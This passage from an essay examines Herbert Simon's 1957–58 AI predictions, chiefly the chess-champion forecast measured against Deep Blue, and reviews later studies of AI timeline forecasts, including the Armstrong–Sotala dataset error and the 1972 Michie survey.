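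They compared the 1997 machine with the version that had lost to Kasparov the year before:

1. IBM had doubled the machine's speed.
2. After discarding moves not worth following up, the machine had perhaps four or five to consider at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead therefore took four or five times as much work.
3. Doubling the speed bought only a fraction of a turn, since log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 and log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43.
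4. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge.

They used "knowledge" to mean a large library of openings, better judgement of the positions at the end of each search, and an ability to notice patterns and weigh the pieces differently in different kinds of position. They pointed out that human players have the same three kinds of knowledge.

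The argument explains well what changed between 1996 and 1997, but it doesn't explain why the machine was strong in the first place. Simon and Munakata put its search at about 18 billion positions every three minutes, and thought that a human almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches. By the same arithmetic, cutting the machine's search to 1,000 positions would shorten its lookahead by ten to twelve turns. Its chess knowledge would hardly have made up for that. They accepted that its basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human".

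Deep Blue's selectivity was not all heuristic, either. It used the alpha–beta procedure, which skips replies that cannot affect the choice of move and so reaches the same answer as a full search. Simon does deserve some credit for this, since the Chessprogramming wiki lists him and Newell among the procedure's several independent inventors.

In private Simon seems to have taken a less comfortable view of the match. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, who met him almost weekly from 1990 to 1995, wrote his obituary for a computer-games journal. Gobet (2001), in *Herbert A. Simon*, reports that the result left him "both pleased and disappointed". He was pleased because he thought it vindicated his prediction, and disappointed because brute force had done the job and heuristic search had not. (Gobet also has Simon calling 30 years instead of ten a small error. The real figure was nearly 40, as Simon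 had said himself.)

Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) raised a different doubt in reply to Sullivan's mailing-list post. He argued that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to Kasparov's style and that the machine would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for a world championship. That makes the exact year less certain, but it would not have troubled Simon much, because he had expected a champion that chose its moves roughly as people do, and Deep Blue did not choose its moves that way.

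### Would he have been right to make them again?

In September 1998 William Rapaport asked Simon by email where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave him the reference, advised him to read the whole article, and said he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position, "and for the same reasons", and joked about himself, "Some people never seem to learn."

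The description "highly successful" is hard to accept, because the chess champion came almost 30 years late and no computer had proved an important new theorem by the deadline. Simon still had reasonable grounds for optimism in 1957. He and Newell had made such fast progress over the previous two years that ten more must have seemed a long time. In October 1955 they had agreed to program a machine to do geometry before Christmas. They switched to logic because it needed no diagrams, and on 15 December Simon worked through a proof by hand exactly as a computer would. The Logic Theorist produced its first complete proof on a real computer in August 1956. They finished the general design of the General Problem Solver in October 1957, weeks before the talk.

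Chess was the exception. In January 1956 Simon wrote to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied chess players, to explain why the group had put chess aside. They had found that the eye and the parts of the brain closest to it did "too much of the work" in chess, and that this perceptual side of thinking was the hardest to simulate. The group then did almost no work on the chess program until the end of 1957. Simon later credited studies of chess perception, the last of them published in 1973, with solving many of the problems that had made the group switch from chess to logic.

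Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, although his own group had met a serious obstacle in chess and bypassed it. His evidence supported optimism about programs that prove theorems in logic, but it gave him little reason to name any date for chess, and the same reasons would be no stronger if he used them again.

### What colleagues and historians concluded

Berliner judged the prediction by the group's articles on its chess program and thought making it was "not a very scientific thing to do". His memory of the occasion is unreliable, though. He dates the talk to 1956 and calls it Simon's inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society, but it was a banquet address in November 1957. The group's joint article on the program did not appear until 1958, so he probably laughed at the prediction some time after the talk. This strengthens his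 point, because Simon had even less to go on in November 1957 than Berliner supposed.

He attributes the error partly to Simon's personality ("Herb always liked being there first") and partly to a technical limit. Programs of that period could not learn as people do, and he thought there was no hope of a program playing in the human style without that ability. Still, he doubted that anyone would have tried to build such a program without people like Simon.

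McCorduck was also a friend, who had Simon in for sherry most weeks while she was writing her history, so her doubts carry some weight. In her memoir she suggests that critics who accused AI of failed promises might have had his claims in mind, and says that he explained the four predictions for *Machines Who Think* "not entirely convincingly". To explain what drove him to "such farfetched stuff", she points to his fierce competitiveness and his belief that a win counted only if he came from behind. Turkle saw Simon as a missionary who simplified the path ahead to start and protect a new discipline, and left the caveats to others.

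Ambition may explain why Simon named a date in public, but not why he thought a chess champion was so close. McCorduck and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum give an intellectual reason in an earlier book, which Muehlhauser quotes. The first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. On that view, success in logic was already progress towards a chess champion.

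In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier attributes the mistake to the limits of the work itself. He writes that the programs of the 1960s and early 1970s were of little use outside "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas", and that the older researchers gradually realised their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, similarly traces Simon's overconfidence to early programs that did well on simple examples and then failed on harder ones. Simon's letter to de Groot supports this explanation, since he had moved from chess to logic because logic was easier to simulate.

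Russell and Norvig judge the outcome more kindly, saying that the predictions came true, or approximately true, in 40 years instead of ten. But they mention only the predictions about chess and the theorem, leaving out those about music and psychology, whose outcomes are still debatable. This omission makes it look as though Simon was wrong only about the date.

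## What do studies of past AI forecasts show about the predictions?

Most studies of past AI forecasts collect timeline predictions, which state a date by which someone expects human-level AI. None of Simon's four dated predictions does that, so the studies are less useful for assessing the 1958 predictions than for judging whether other early researchers were as optimistic as he was and explaining why people remember some forecasts and forget others.

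### The 2012 study

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had collected from literature published since 1950. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had paid for the search under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

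Few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey, which he counted as one prediction. If someone predicted only partial AI, or AI far beyond human level, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts. Of these, 21 expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates often differed from one another by fifty years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage in predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

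The researchers had expected experts to do badly at predicting AI. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is best where people repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI had never been built, so experts predicting when it would arrive had no earlier cases to learn from.

### Where Simon's statements would fit

Armstrong and Sotala do not name Simon or Newell in their text or references, so the paper doesn't show which of Simon's statements, if any, is among the 95 predictions. The statements would count differently under Armstrong's rules. The 1960 forecast about "any work that a man can do" gives 1980, which is 20 years ahead and in the middle of the popular range. The chess prediction gives 1967, only ten years ahead, and would be included only if a chess champion counts as partial AI. The "visible future" statement would be excluded because it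 has no date.

Even "within twenty years" is ambiguous. If it means a range from 1960 to 1980, the midpoint is 1970. Armstrong says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had to make judgement calls about such phrases.

Predictions of narrow milestones fit badly in a study of human-level AI forecasts because they can come true without human-level AI. If a dataset recorded the chess prediction as "human-level AI by 1967", it would still have listed the prediction as unfulfilled after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts of general AI, avoids this mistake by leaving out the 1958 predictions. Its next entry after Alan Turing's in 1950 is Simon's "any work" forecast, which it dates to 1965.

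But people can check forecasts of narrow milestones, unlike forecasts of human-level AI. When Armstrong published his first results in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, a reader asked whether he had looked separately at forecasts of milestones that computers had since reached, such as chess. Doing so would have let him see whether people who forecast those milestones well gave different dates for human-level AI.

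In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, the same ten-year span Simon had given himself. They split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that was true by 2011. The volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true 42% of the time and could not decide 11% of the time. Reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

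Simon was similarly generous to himself in 1994, when he claimed that three of the four predictions had been right. Independent judges could test that claim well, but even a fair score would be weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because there were only four predictions and two were vague.

### A misread column

The finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who worked on the forecasting project AI Impacts, had been using the public dataset for other purposes and noticed that it had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016).

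The dataset had a column for how each person arrived at a date, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was given to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. As far as Grace could tell, it meant either that an expert had given a date without reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore have counted as a non-expert.

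Five people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was listed among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

The correction doesn't show that experts are better at this, only that the study had not compared them with anyone. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what people did for a living:

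| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but people trying to build general AI appear to have been more optimistic than other AI researchers, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to take up that work.

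Some of the 2012 results still hold. The predictions still disagree widely, and 34 of the original 95 still place AI 16 to 25 years ahead, since that count does not depend on who made them. The data also still don't support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

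The comparison with failed predictions has a separate problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though forecasters made the same predictions each time. So if failed predictions and all predictions have the same spread, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

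The same bias affects which forecasts become famous. Simon gave himself ten years, so Dreyfus could hold him to account in 1967. A 1957 forecast that human-level AI was a century away can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2057.

### Six early forecasts

AI Impacts checked whether early forecasters were unusually optimistic. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version of the collection, with 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and some entries that "did not seem to be predictions about general artificial intelligence". It also added some predictions that the original had missed.

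Six of the 65 dated from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years ahead, 30 years being the median for the set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, and none affected the others, the probability of all six doing so would be:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

This calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, so the evidence that early forecasters were more optimistic than later ones may be weaker than it looks. AI was then a tiny field whose leaders knew each other's opinions. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If the six forecasts amounted to only two independent opinions, the probability would be (1/2)², or 25%.

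The six are not a random sample of what people thought, either. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it, and predicting AI soon is more striking than predicting it late. AI Impacts estimates that such effects move the median by less than a decade, but it bases this mostly on comparing modern statements with modern surveys. The effect could be larger for statements from the 1960s, which were collected only if people still found them interesting fifty years later.

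Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the original collection while at the Singularity Institute, later warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. He found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. He also found early forecasts that the collection had missed.

### What other researchers expected

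A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of opinion beyond the famous names. Donald Michie reported it the following year as a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results for when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
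| More than 50 years | 42% |

The largest group was the most cautious, and it was right, since 2022 came without human-level AI.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. The survey had 63 respondents, but the original MIRI dataset, which held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, gave it the same weight as one person's opinion. The dataset also accidentally listed the survey a second time, under the names of two researchers who had discussed it in a paper.

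AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about how the poll was conducted, and it's unclear whether he ran it himself. The respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. The timing is a bigger problem for judging Simon, because by 1972 his deadline was five years in the past and the respondents had seen machine translation fail and chess programs fall short. The poll shows that most researchers did not then expect human-level AI within 20 years, but they may have been more hopeful in 1957.

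Muehlhauser knew of no earlier survey, so he read what individual researchers had written. He concluded that the early hype was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine that could design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

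But people have exaggerated the hype in retelling it. In the most extreme quotation, from Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach was a careless reporter at best. He misspelled the name of the robot the article was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months by itself, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

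Some experts were cautious all along. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers and brains worked in very different ways, and that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of machine. Two years later he compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers". He expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming, Simon's speciality, over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

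John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical than Shannon, though he said he was no expert on computers. At the same 1961 event, John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered bets on what existing computers might eventually do, and Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

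It's hard to know how many researchers agreed with Shannon. Muehlhauser found that most early papers on AI gave no opinion about the speed of progress, and he suggested that sceptics had less reason to write about it than optimists. He guessed that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading and conversation, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He said he could not be sure, because he already knew how things had turned out.

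### Should people have listened to Dreyfus?

In their 2014 study, Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, who had proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers were McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM computer designer. They had built machines and programs and had divided the problem into sensible parts. A neutral observer at the time should therefore have trusted them over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, but in hindsight he was closer to the truth.

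Armstrong and colleagues attribute part of Dreyfus's success to the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. He had identified a pattern in AI research of early success followed by stagnation. They also credit him with seeing how much trouble ambiguity and context would give computers. They think he overstated a good case by suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. By 2014, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce readable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

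This judgement is fair overall but too generous about chess. They credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting in 1965 that decent chess computers were "still a long way off", although Mac Hack beat him two years later. They also say he seemed very knowledgeable about work in AI, but don't mention the errors Papert had found.

Armstrong and colleagues say that most outsiders' predictions are wrong, and that it was hard to tell in 1965 that Dreyfus's would be an exception. Muehlhauser's reading of another early critic supports them. Four years before Dreyfus, the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that machine intelligence was incompatible with a famous theorem in logic. Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters. Few people cite Taube now, so anyone who judges AI's early critics by those still cited will overestimate them.

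### The predictions in current arguments

Writers still use the 1958 predictions in arguments about AI timelines. The website Boys Who Cried AI, whose entries run into 2026, puts them first in a list of 34 forecasts. It quotes only the chess prediction and files it under "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI). The label is wrong, but the verdict is correct because the site scores the prediction on chess alone. The site also uses the label loosely for other forecasts, including one from 2015 that the son of an engineer working on self-driving cars would not need a driving licence.

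A bigger problem is how the site chooses its forecasts. Twenty of the 34 are closed, and the site marks all 20 as incorrect. It omits Simon's later, accurate estimate for chess. The other 14 are still open and include recent forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A list without successes can't show how often AI forecasts fail, but readers may well conclude from this one that the open forecasts will fail too.

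Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an August 2026 list of 29 forecasts, has the same limitation, but its editors state that they include only forecasts that missed their deadlines. They also warn readers that Minsky disputed his quotation in *Life*, whereas Boys Who Cried AI repeats the quotation without comment.

*overly optimistic ai claims*, a course page from 2025 or later, lists the chess and theorem predictions alongside "any work a man can do". It dates the chess prediction to 1957 and credits Simon, but dates the theorem prediction to 1958 and credits Simon and Newell, which makes a single set of predictions look like two separate mistakes. It scores the chess prediction properly. But its stated purpose is to help readers "calibrate our expectations for current AI forecasts", which requires some way of drawing conclusions about general AI from a prediction about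 chess.

Multiplying today's forecasts by the size of Simon's error would assume that people misjudge general AI by about as much as he misjudged chess and mathematics, and his record gives no reason to think so. He was off by a factor of about four on chess and two to seven on the theorem, depending on which proof counts. Applying those factors would turn a forecast of human-level AI in five years into one of 10 to 35 years.
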